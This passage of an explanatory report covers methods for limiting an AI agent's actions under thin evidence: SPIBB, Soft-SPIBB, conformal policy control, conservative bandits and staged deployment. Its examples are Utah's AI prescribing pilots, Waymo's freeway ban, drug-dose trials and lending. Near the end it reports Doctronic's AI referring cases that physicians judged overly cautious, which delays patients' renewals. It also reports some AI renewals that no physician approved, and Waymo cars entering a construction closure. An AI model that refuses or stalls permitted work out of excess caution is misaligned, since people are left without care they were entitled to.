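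A variant allows the new policy to use a rarely seen action less often than the baseline, but never more often. It lacks the original method's guarantee but was generally even safer in the tests. The variant would suit the warranty agent, which could then abandon immediate payments after a few bad results but couldn't expand them after a few good ones.

### Letting the permitted change grow with the data

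SPIBB treats an action with 9 examples very differently from one with 10. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this jump with a gradual rule, Soft-SPIBB. In every state x, the new policy π must satisfy

Σ e(x,a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all actions a. The baseline policy is π_b, so the expression between the bars is the change in an action's probability. The uncertainty about the action, e(x,a), is proportional to one over the square root of its count. The user sets the budget ε, which applies separately in each state and, unlike Chen's budget for side effects, doesn't run down as the agent acts.

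Suppose e is exactly one over the square root of the count, and ε is 0.05. The log holds 40 burnt-wiring claims, of which the handlers paid 4 immediately and inspected 36. Moving a probability m from inspecting to paying changes both probabilities by m, so the sum is m/√4 + m/√36, or about 0.67m. The most that can move is therefore 7.5 percentage points. With 100 times as many claims, each e is a tenth as large, and ten times as much probability can move:

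| Past claims | Paid immediately | Inspected | Probability that can move | Highest share paid immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 11 | 3.8 points | 13.8% |
| 40 | 4 | 36 | 7.5 points | 17.5% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 75 points | 85% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 18,000 | No limit | 100% |

If the handlers treat both products alike, the first row describes the oven and the last describes the appliance. SPIBB would allow no change for the oven at any threshold above 1, because the log has only one immediate payment.

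Soft-SPIBB comes close to formalizing the proposal because it ties the permitted change to the amount of data. That change grows with the square root of the number of observations, whereas the dollar limit based on a clean track record grew roughly in proportion to the number of cases.

Nadjahi and colleagues prove two guarantees. The simpler one requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, according to the log. For a one-step decision such as a warranty payment, the new policy then falls short of the baseline by at most ε times the largest possible gain or loss. But the proof requires an e about 2.7 times as large in this example at 90% confidence, so the oven's share of immediate payments could rise by only 1.4 points. The other guarantee covers more extensive learning, but Wienhöft and colleagues point out that it relies on an assumption that rarely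 holds.

In tests on random problems with a strong baseline, a fast approximate version of Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. It was slightly unsafe only when the baseline was very good and the data contained fewer than 20 trajectories. It also did better than SPIBB on the helicopter task and was less sensitive to the user's choice of setting. Neither method has a guarantee when it uses a neural network.

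Later work has mostly tried to get more from the same data. With the tighter bounds of Wienhöft and colleagues, SPIBB needed about half as much data to start improving on the baseline in the grid test.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) pools counts from situations that the user knows to have the same probabilities. The manufacturer could pool oven and appliance claims for checks on expiry dates, but not for burnt wiring. The paper also rules out some actions without any data. For example, a $300 engineer's visit to inspect a $20 door seal costs more than paying the claim, even if the claim is invalid. Together, these methods improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude in tests.

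SPIBB is still in use. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a practical alternative to methods that need substantial data for every action in every state.

### Setting the departure from a risk tolerance

ε is hard to choose for a warranty agent, but a manufacturer can more easily say how many wrong payments it will tolerate. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set this *risk tolerance*, α, and calculates how far the new policy may depart from a safe one. If α is 5%, then on average at most one claim in twenty should end in a wrong payment.

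The method starts from the *likelihood ratio*, the new policy's probability for an action divided by the safe policy's. Suppose the safe policy pays 10% of burnt-wiring claims immediately and inspects 90%, while the new policy would pay 60% immediately and inspect 40%. The ratio is 60/10 = 6 for paying and 40/90 ≈ 0.44 for inspecting.

The method caps each new probability at β times the safe one, then rescales the capped probabilities so that they add up to 100%. When β is 2, the cap reduces the probability of immediate payment from 60% to 20% and leaves inspection at 40%. After rescaling, the agent pays immediately 33% of the time and inspects 67% of the time. The result is the handlers' policy when β is 0.44 and the agent's own policy when β is 6.

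The agent can follow the capped policy without retraining by using *rejection sampling*. It proposes an action from its own policy, and a filter accepts the proposal with probability β × (safe probability)/(new probability), or always if this value exceeds 1. After a rejection, the agent proposes again. With β = 2, the filter accepts about 20 of every 60 proposals to pay immediately and all 40 proposals to inspect, so immediate payments make up the required 33% of accepted actions. A drawback is that two customers with identical claims may be treated differently purely by chance.

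### How the data determine β

The manufacturer has seen results only under the handlers' policy, but it can reweight them to estimate the new policy's risk. If the new policy would pay immediately three times as often as the handlers do, each logged immediate payment counts three times. The method also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest weight, in case the next claim goes badly. It then raises β from its safest value and stops before the estimated risk exceeds α.

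Suppose the handlers made no wrong payments in 100 claims, and the new policy would pay a share p immediately. Each of the 10 logged immediate payments gets a weight of p/0.1, or 10p. The weights of all 100 claims still add up to 100, and the imaginary case adds another 10p. The estimated risk is therefore 10p/(100 + 10p). With α at 5%, p can be at most 53%. The same calculation for other logs gives:

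| Past claims, all handled correctly | Largest β | Share paid immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | None | 10%, the handlers' share |
| 20 | 0.47 | 10.5% |
| 60 | 1.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 4.4 | 53% |
| 200 | 6 or more | 60%, the agent's own choice |

With 12 claims, the imaginary case alone raises the estimated risk of the handlers' own policy to 1 in 13, or 7.7%. That is above 5%, so the method can't justify any departure. It needs at least 19 clean cases to justify one, the same minimum as for the 95% conformal margin discussed earlier. If the manufacturer would accept a risk of 10%, the 12 oven claims would allow immediate payments to rise from 10% to about 13%.

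Mistakes in the log reduce β sharply. If one of the 10 immediate payments among the 100 claims had been wrong, the permitted share would fall from 53% to 26%.

The estimated loss also depends on the largest possible loss. Suppose the manufacturer measures loss in dollars and the agent can pay up to $9,000. With 200 clean claims, the imaginary case adds about $45 per claim to the estimated loss, even under the handlers' policy. A payment limit of $100 would reduce this to about 50 cents. An ordinary payment limit can therefore allow the agent to depart further from the handlers' policy on the same evidence.

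### What the guarantee covers

Choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would normally reintroduce the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues address this by extending *conformal risk control*, a 2024 method that chooses a setting to keep the average loss below a target. The original method assumes a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Their version doesn't need this assumption because it starts with the safest setting and requires every setting along the way to pass.

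They prove that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s,

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures how much β depends on individual past cases. Specifically, s is the average relative change in β when a different case takes the place of one in the data. If α is 5%, B is 1 and s is 2%, the bound is 6.9%. With little data, one case can change β a lot, so thin evidence can weaken the guarantee as well as lower β.

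The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that losses have a known maximum, and that both policies give some probability to the same actions. It also assumes that some value of β passes the test. Calculating the exact weights takes too much computation to be practical, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations that the theorem doesn't cover. They also assume that the user can calculate each policy's probabilities. A manufacturer would probably have to estimate these for its human handlers, and perhaps for a commercial language model too.

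The guarantee applies only to the average over all claims, which is a serious weakness for the oven. If the manufacturer calibrated one β on all its claims, the agent could make a wrong payment on every oven claim without noticeably affecting the average. A separate β for the oven would avoid this, but it would have to be calibrated on only 12 claims. SPIBB counts examples separately in each state, so claims for other products don't count as oven examples as long as the state includes the product.

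### Three experiments

The first experiment tested the extended form of conformal risk control rather than the policy method. Prinster and colleagues split GPT-3.5's answers to about 4,900 medical questions into individual statements, removed those with low confidence scores, and measured the share of the remaining statements that were false. A stricter filter can raise this share by removing true statements. Across 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, their method kept the average share of false statements at or below the target. It also retained at least as many true statements as two existing methods, and often many more.

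The second experiment tested the policy method on a program that chooses which records to learn from, using datasets on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. The program started with 48 records, about 10 of them for calibration, and added 10 more one at a time. An artificial rule put some records off limits, and the program tended to move towards these because it favoured unusual records. With α at 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the program's predictions improved, in some cases beyond what it achieved without any control. The initial calibration set was slightly smaller than the oven's file, but the tolerance was four times the 5% used for the warranty agent.

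In the third, a small language model designed sequences in a simulation of protein engineering, where some sequences are impossible to make. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon impossible. The method kept this share under control while the designs continued to improve. With α above 0.6, the controlled model slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on impossible sequences.

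A limit on departures can therefore improve performance as well as safety, at least when failed attempts use up a limited number of trials. But a tolerance of more than 60% makes sense only because a failed design in a simulation does so little harm. The result doesn't suggest that a warranty agent would do better under a tight limit on wrong payments.

### When the baseline is little help

A new product may have no established policy. The manufacturer could use "send every claim to a handler" as the baseline, which is safe but never lets the agent pay. Both methods would then keep the agent from paying, no matter how many claims the handlers approved.

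If nobody has written down the existing policy, the manufacturer can estimate it from the log, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes for SPIBB. A poor policy is harder to work with, because SPIBB only aims to do about as well as the baseline, which helps little if the handlers often pay invalid claims. Prinster and colleagues let the user raise α until the existing policy counts as safe, but this weakens the guarantee correspondingly.

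Neither method can discover a good action that nobody has tried. Perhaps the best response to many burnt-wiring claims is to post the customer a $15 connector. If the handlers have never done this, the action's count is zero, so SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of zero. Conformal Policy Control multiplies that zero by β and gets the same result. Someone would have to send a connector outside these rules before the agent could learn to do it.

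Counts don't fall when conditions change, so SPIBB will keep using claims from before the oven was redesigned unless someone removes or discounts them. Wienhöft and colleagues cite an extension of safe policy improvement to changing environments. Prinster and colleagues assume that the mix of situations stays stable, and suggest monitoring for shifts and recalibrating when necessary.

Sometimes the baseline stops being safe. If the handlers are no better than the agent at spotting AI-generated photographs, for example, returning the agent to their policy would repeat their mistakes.

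## Widening deployment in stages, and what waiting costs

A company can also limit an agent by restricting the cases, people and places it serves. The warranty agent could start with appliance claims in one country, then, as results come in, add other countries and finally the ovens. Utah is testing this kind of staged deployment on medical prescriptions.

### Two pilots in Utah

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves only adults, doesn't cover severe acne, and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

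For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every one afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The details differ in the company's plan, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), where two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions and the final sample is 10% of each month's prescriptions.

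Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can't use its permission for any service outside its proposal, however good its results, and the permission lasts 12 months unless the parties extend it.

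An earlier pilot covers far more drugs. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals for 192 drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review each renewal for the first 250 patients before it is issued, and each renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it is issued. Physicians then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

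Reviewing a prescription afterwards protects patients only if the harm is still reversible. Skin irritation from a cream usually is, so acne is a sensible place to start.

### What 100 and 500 patients can show

The zero-failure bound used earlier for clean payments gives a quick answer. A hundred patients without a serious adverse event are consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. The requirement of no serious events will therefore catch a common danger but probably miss a rare one:

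| True rate of serious harm | Chance that 100 patients show none | Chance that 500 patients show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The later sampling won't find rare errors quickly either. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, a 10% sample will include one such error per 10,000 prescriptions on average. Under Nolla's plan, a physician also reviews every case with a side effect or an escalation, which partly makes up for this.

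The agreement requirement is noisy over the first 100 cases. Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. If the true agreement rate is exactly 96% and each patient counts once, the system has about a 20% chance of falling below 95%. A system with a true rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing.

The agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other cases, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This record meets Nolla's 95% rule only if approval by either physician counts as agreement. The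 reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

Doctronic's list of drugs is so long that its patients provide little evidence about most of the drugs on it. If patients were spread evenly, 250 would provide 1.3 cases per drug, and 1,250 would provide 6.5. In practice most requests will be for a few common drugs, so the AI could reach the final phase without ever having renewed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug on the list.

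The thresholds look chosen rather than derived. The Doctronic agreement lists measures such as physician agreement but sets no pass marks for them, and it doesn't explain why the first phase has 250 patients. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the AI must show "consistent safety" before each new phase, but doesn't specify what error rate that would rule out.

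Taneja and Weber work backwards from a tolerated rate of harm. If the state did the same, it would need about 3,000 patients without a serious event to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. It may have good reasons to accept fewer patients for acne creams, but it could have said what rate of harm it was accepting.

### A long record with a gap in it

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a far longer record. In November 2026, Fortune reported that, by the company's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had. The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

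Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another incident involved highway patrol cars. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but the problem persisted. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' behaviour "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

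The crash statistics can be accurate and the ban still justified. Suppose, for illustration, that a Waymo car meets a freeway construction closure once every million miles. The 270 million miles would then include only 270 such encounters, and three failures would be one per 90 million miles but one per 90 encounters. The three cars entered the same closure, presumably running much the same software, so their failures may reflect one mistake rather than three.

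The state restricted the cars on freeways without stopping them on city streets, where the evidence was much better. A narrower ban, covering only construction closures, would have relied on the cars to recognise a closure, which they had failed to do. A limit on a sparse condition works only if someone can tell when the condition applies. If the warranty agent sometimes mistakes an industrial oven for a kitchen appliance, its $100 oven limit won't protect the manufacturer, so the limit should cover every product the agent might confuse with an oven.

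### Drug doses and bank capital

Drug trials and bank regulation have tied size to data for much longer, and their rules handle thin evidence in different ways.

In the first human trial of a drug, researchers usually start with a very small dose. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose* (2005) takes the highest dose that caused no significant harm in animals, converts it to a human equivalent, and divides by a safety factor, normally at least ten. If that dose is 50 mg per kilogram in rats, the human equivalent is about 8 mg per kilogram, so volunteers would start at about 0.8 mg per kilogram. The guidance describes ten as a historically accepted value that researchers should adjust to the evidence. They might use a larger factor if the drug's effects in animals were severe or hard to monitor.

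Many cancer trials use the "3+3" design. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one has a serious side effect, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of these additional patients has one. If two or more patients at a dose have serious side effects, the trial stops raising the dose.

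Three patients are too few to rule out a side-effect rate of 63%, even if none of them has a problem. If the true rate at the current dose is 30%, the trial moves to a higher dose about half the time, and if it is 50%, about 17% of the time. The protection comes mainly from the small steps, because each dose is evidence only for the next one. The manufacturer could copy this by using $100 payments to justify $200 payments, and those to justify $400 ones. This would avoid the earlier mistake of treating thousands of $10 payments as evidence about a $50,000 claim.

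Stages help only if the results of one arrive before the next begins. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 at intervals of about ten minutes. The first symptoms appeared about an hour later, after all six had received it, and all became critically ill. Their dose was one five-hundredth of one that hadn't harmed monkeys. Eastwood and colleagues (2010) concluded that the monkey tests failed to predict the reaction because certain immune cells in those monkeys lacked the molecule that the drug targets. The animal evidence was plentiful but not relevant enough. European guidance now recommends dosing one volunteer first and waiting before dosing the others.

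Banks can trade when price data is thin, but they must hold more *capital*, their own money, to absorb possible losses. With permission, they can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), an international standard, a model may cover a risk factor, such as the yield on a company's bonds, only if there are enough real price observations for it. There must be either 100 in the past year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period.

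If a risk factor fails this test, the bank has to calculate its loss in a stress scenario and hold extra capital against that loss. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the largest possible loss. It can still make the trade if the expected profit is worth the extra capital.

These thresholds also look chosen rather than derived. Twenty-four observations a year is two a month, and the Committee's 2016 version had allowed no more than a month between observations. But the 90-day condition usefully adds to a simple count by stopping a bank from relying on a burst of old prices. The oven, with two claims a year, would fail this test. Under a similar rule, the manufacturer could let the agent pay oven claims but set aside the full amount of each payment, rather than the expected 25%, until an audit. The manufacturer would then bear the cost of having little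 evidence, without delaying the customer's payment.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Starting small is wasteful if small actions reveal little. In a cancer trial, for example, a patient on a very low dose is unlikely to benefit and provides little information about higher doses. In *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (1997), Simon and colleagues proposed treating one patient at a time and doubling the dose until side effects appear, then returning to small steps. In simulations based on 20 earlier trials, this greatly reduced the number of patients who got doses too low to do much, but it made side effects somewhat more severe. An agent's limit could similarly rise quickly while the amounts are trivial and more slowly once a mistake would cause harm.

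Some defaults also prevent anyone from finding out whether a different action would have been right. When the agent refers an oven claim to a handler, the manufacturer still finds out whether the claim was valid, so waiting doesn't reduce what it learns. But a lender that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, the handlers have never posted the connector for burnt wiring, so nobody has found out whether it would fix the fault.

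Suppose posting a connector costs $150, counting the courier and the customer's extra day without an oven, and saves a $300 engineer's visit if it works. The manufacturer thinks it works either 20% or 70% of the time, and considers both equally likely. The average is 45%, so the expected loss from a trial is $15, and an agent that looks only at the next claim will never try it.

Ten trials cost $150 on average. Suppose the manufacturer adopts the connector if it works in at least five of them. If the true rate is 70%, the connector is adopted 95% of the time, and each later claim then saves $60. If the true rate is 20%, it is adopted only 3% of the time, and each later claim then loses $90. On average across both rates, the trials gain about $27 per later claim and recover their cost after six. With 500 later claims, the net gain is about $13,400.

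For the rare oven, however, ten trials would take five years at two claims a year, and recovering their cost would take another three. Learning is worth least when there are few future cases to use it on, as is often true in sparse domains. Acting to learn is easiest to justify for a new product that the manufacturer expects to sell widely, because there is little evidence now and what is learned will apply to many later cases.

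### Paying for trials out of earlier gains

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule for how much the agent may lose on such trials. A *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, is a repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs. In the paper's version, one option is a default whose payoff is known, and the total payoff must at every moment stay above a chosen share, such as 90%, of what the default alone would have earned.

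At each step, the algorithm picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. It then calculates what the total would be if this choice and earlier experiments all came in at the low end of their plausible range. If that total is still above the required share, the algorithm takes the option. Otherwise it takes the default, which adds to the gains available for later experiments.

Suppose the agent's usual way of handling claims is worth $40 per claim, and the manufacturer will risk 10% of that. Each ordinary claim then adds $4 to the amount the agent can risk. A failed connector trial loses $150, and the agent can take that risk after 47 ordinary claims. If the trial failed, the total would still be $1,730, just above 90% of the $1,920 that 48 ordinary claims would have brought in.

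If each product had to fund its own trials, the first oven trial would have to wait more than 23 years. Appliance claims could fund it much sooner. A shared budget therefore helps address the complaint that rare cases never qualify, because gains from common cases fund the first attempts on rare ones.

Wu and colleagues prove that the extra loss from this caution grows no faster than logarithmically with the number of decisions. Risking 5% instead of 10% roughly doubles that loss. They also prove that no algorithm could do much better. Their experiments used simulated payoffs, so the support for the method is mainly mathematical.

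The rule protects the total of gains and losses, which is fine when one company bears them all. It is less suitable for Doctronic, because on-time pills for 47 patients don't compensate the 48th for a dangerous renewal. Using the rule also requires knowing how bad a trial could be. Even with a shared budget, two oven claims a year will produce only two results a year. For such products, the manufacturer may have to keep a handler, at a cost of $80 a year.

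### When the default does harm

Every method that falls back on a default assumes the default is acceptable. Medical Economics (2026) quotes the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, can't get an appointment for three weeks, and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic's proposal notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Doctronic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the shortage exists regardless.

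The five-month results suggest that excessive caution was the more common error. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests. In about 2 of every 100 requests, the AI recommended a renewal that neither reviewing physician approved. These are small samples, and one wrong renewal could do more harm than many unnecessary referrals.

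Utah's AI office welcomed overcaution in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The office said that reducing overcaution would eventually improve access to care, but that it wasn't in a hurry. Seven months after the start, the pilot was still in its first phase. About three months in, the office said in a status report, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The state was therefore measuring the risks of going ahead before the harm from waiting, although it could have followed patients waiting for ordinary renewals from the first day.

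With that figure, the state could count the harm of waiting against the default, as the earlier thermostat example did. It could also look for an action smaller than a full approval but better than nothing. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. For a drug with few past cases, it might issue only 30 days' supply while a physician reviews the file. That would keep a patient on blood pressure pills for most of that time, with a third of the largest supply the AI can approve. It wouldn't help when even a short supply is dangerous, and the physician would still have to do the review within the month.

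### People with thin records

There is less evidence for some groups of patients, just as there is for some products. Nolla's AI relies partly on a face scan, and acne can look different on very dark skin. Suppose one patient in twenty has very dark skin. The first 100 patients will include about five such people, and the first 500 about 25. Even if the AI makes no mistakes, the results are consistent with an error rate for this group of up to 45% after 100 patients and 11% after 500, although the record for all patients looks excellent.

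If the state ignores the difference, these patients bear a risk that nobody has measured, but if it sets a separate threshold for them, they wait about twenty times as long. The state could reduce both problems by recruiting more of these patients into the first stage, while physicians still approve every prescription. This works only if enough patients want to take part.

The effect can be large in lending. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, partly because their credit files contain less information. They estimate that making the scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates. A lender can therefore turn down reliable borrowers from one group more often because it knows less about them.

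Lenders often give a new borrower a small credit line and raise it as the borrower repays. If 15 of 100 new borrowers default, the lender loses at most $4,500 with lines of $300, compared with $45,000 with lines of $3,000. It also learns which 85 repay, which it couldn't learn by refusing all 100. Bookmakers similarly limit their losses by learning from small bets.

There is some evidence that lending to such people is worthwhile. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Credit Access*, persuaded a South African lender to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. The resulting loans were profitable, and the reconsidered applicants were more likely to keep their jobs. In Kenya, the M-Shwari service offers small loans by mobile phone, including to people with little or no banking history. Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*,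 compared people just above and just below the service's eligibility threshold. Those who qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to cut expenses after a setback such as an illness.

*Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards* (2018), by Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, followed first-time borrowers in Mexico, with less encouraging results. Default was common and hard to predict from the information available beforehand. Changing the interest rate or the minimum payment had little effect on it. The size of the credit line therefore matters more, since it is one of the few other things the lender can control. But none of the three studies varied the starting limit at random, so they don't show how low it should be or how quickly it should rise.

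Small credit lines also leave part of the inequality in place, because even a reliable borrower can't replace a car with a $300 line. Someone who repays $300 also may not repay $3,000, and dishonest borrowers can repay small amounts on purpose to get a larger line.

For the oven, a starting line would mean paying the first $100 of a claim immediately and sending the rest to a handler. But $100 would barely help a restaurant with a $9,000 claim. A promise that a handler will decide within a day would be more useful, and it would add little to the $40 cost of a review if the manufacturer has staff available.
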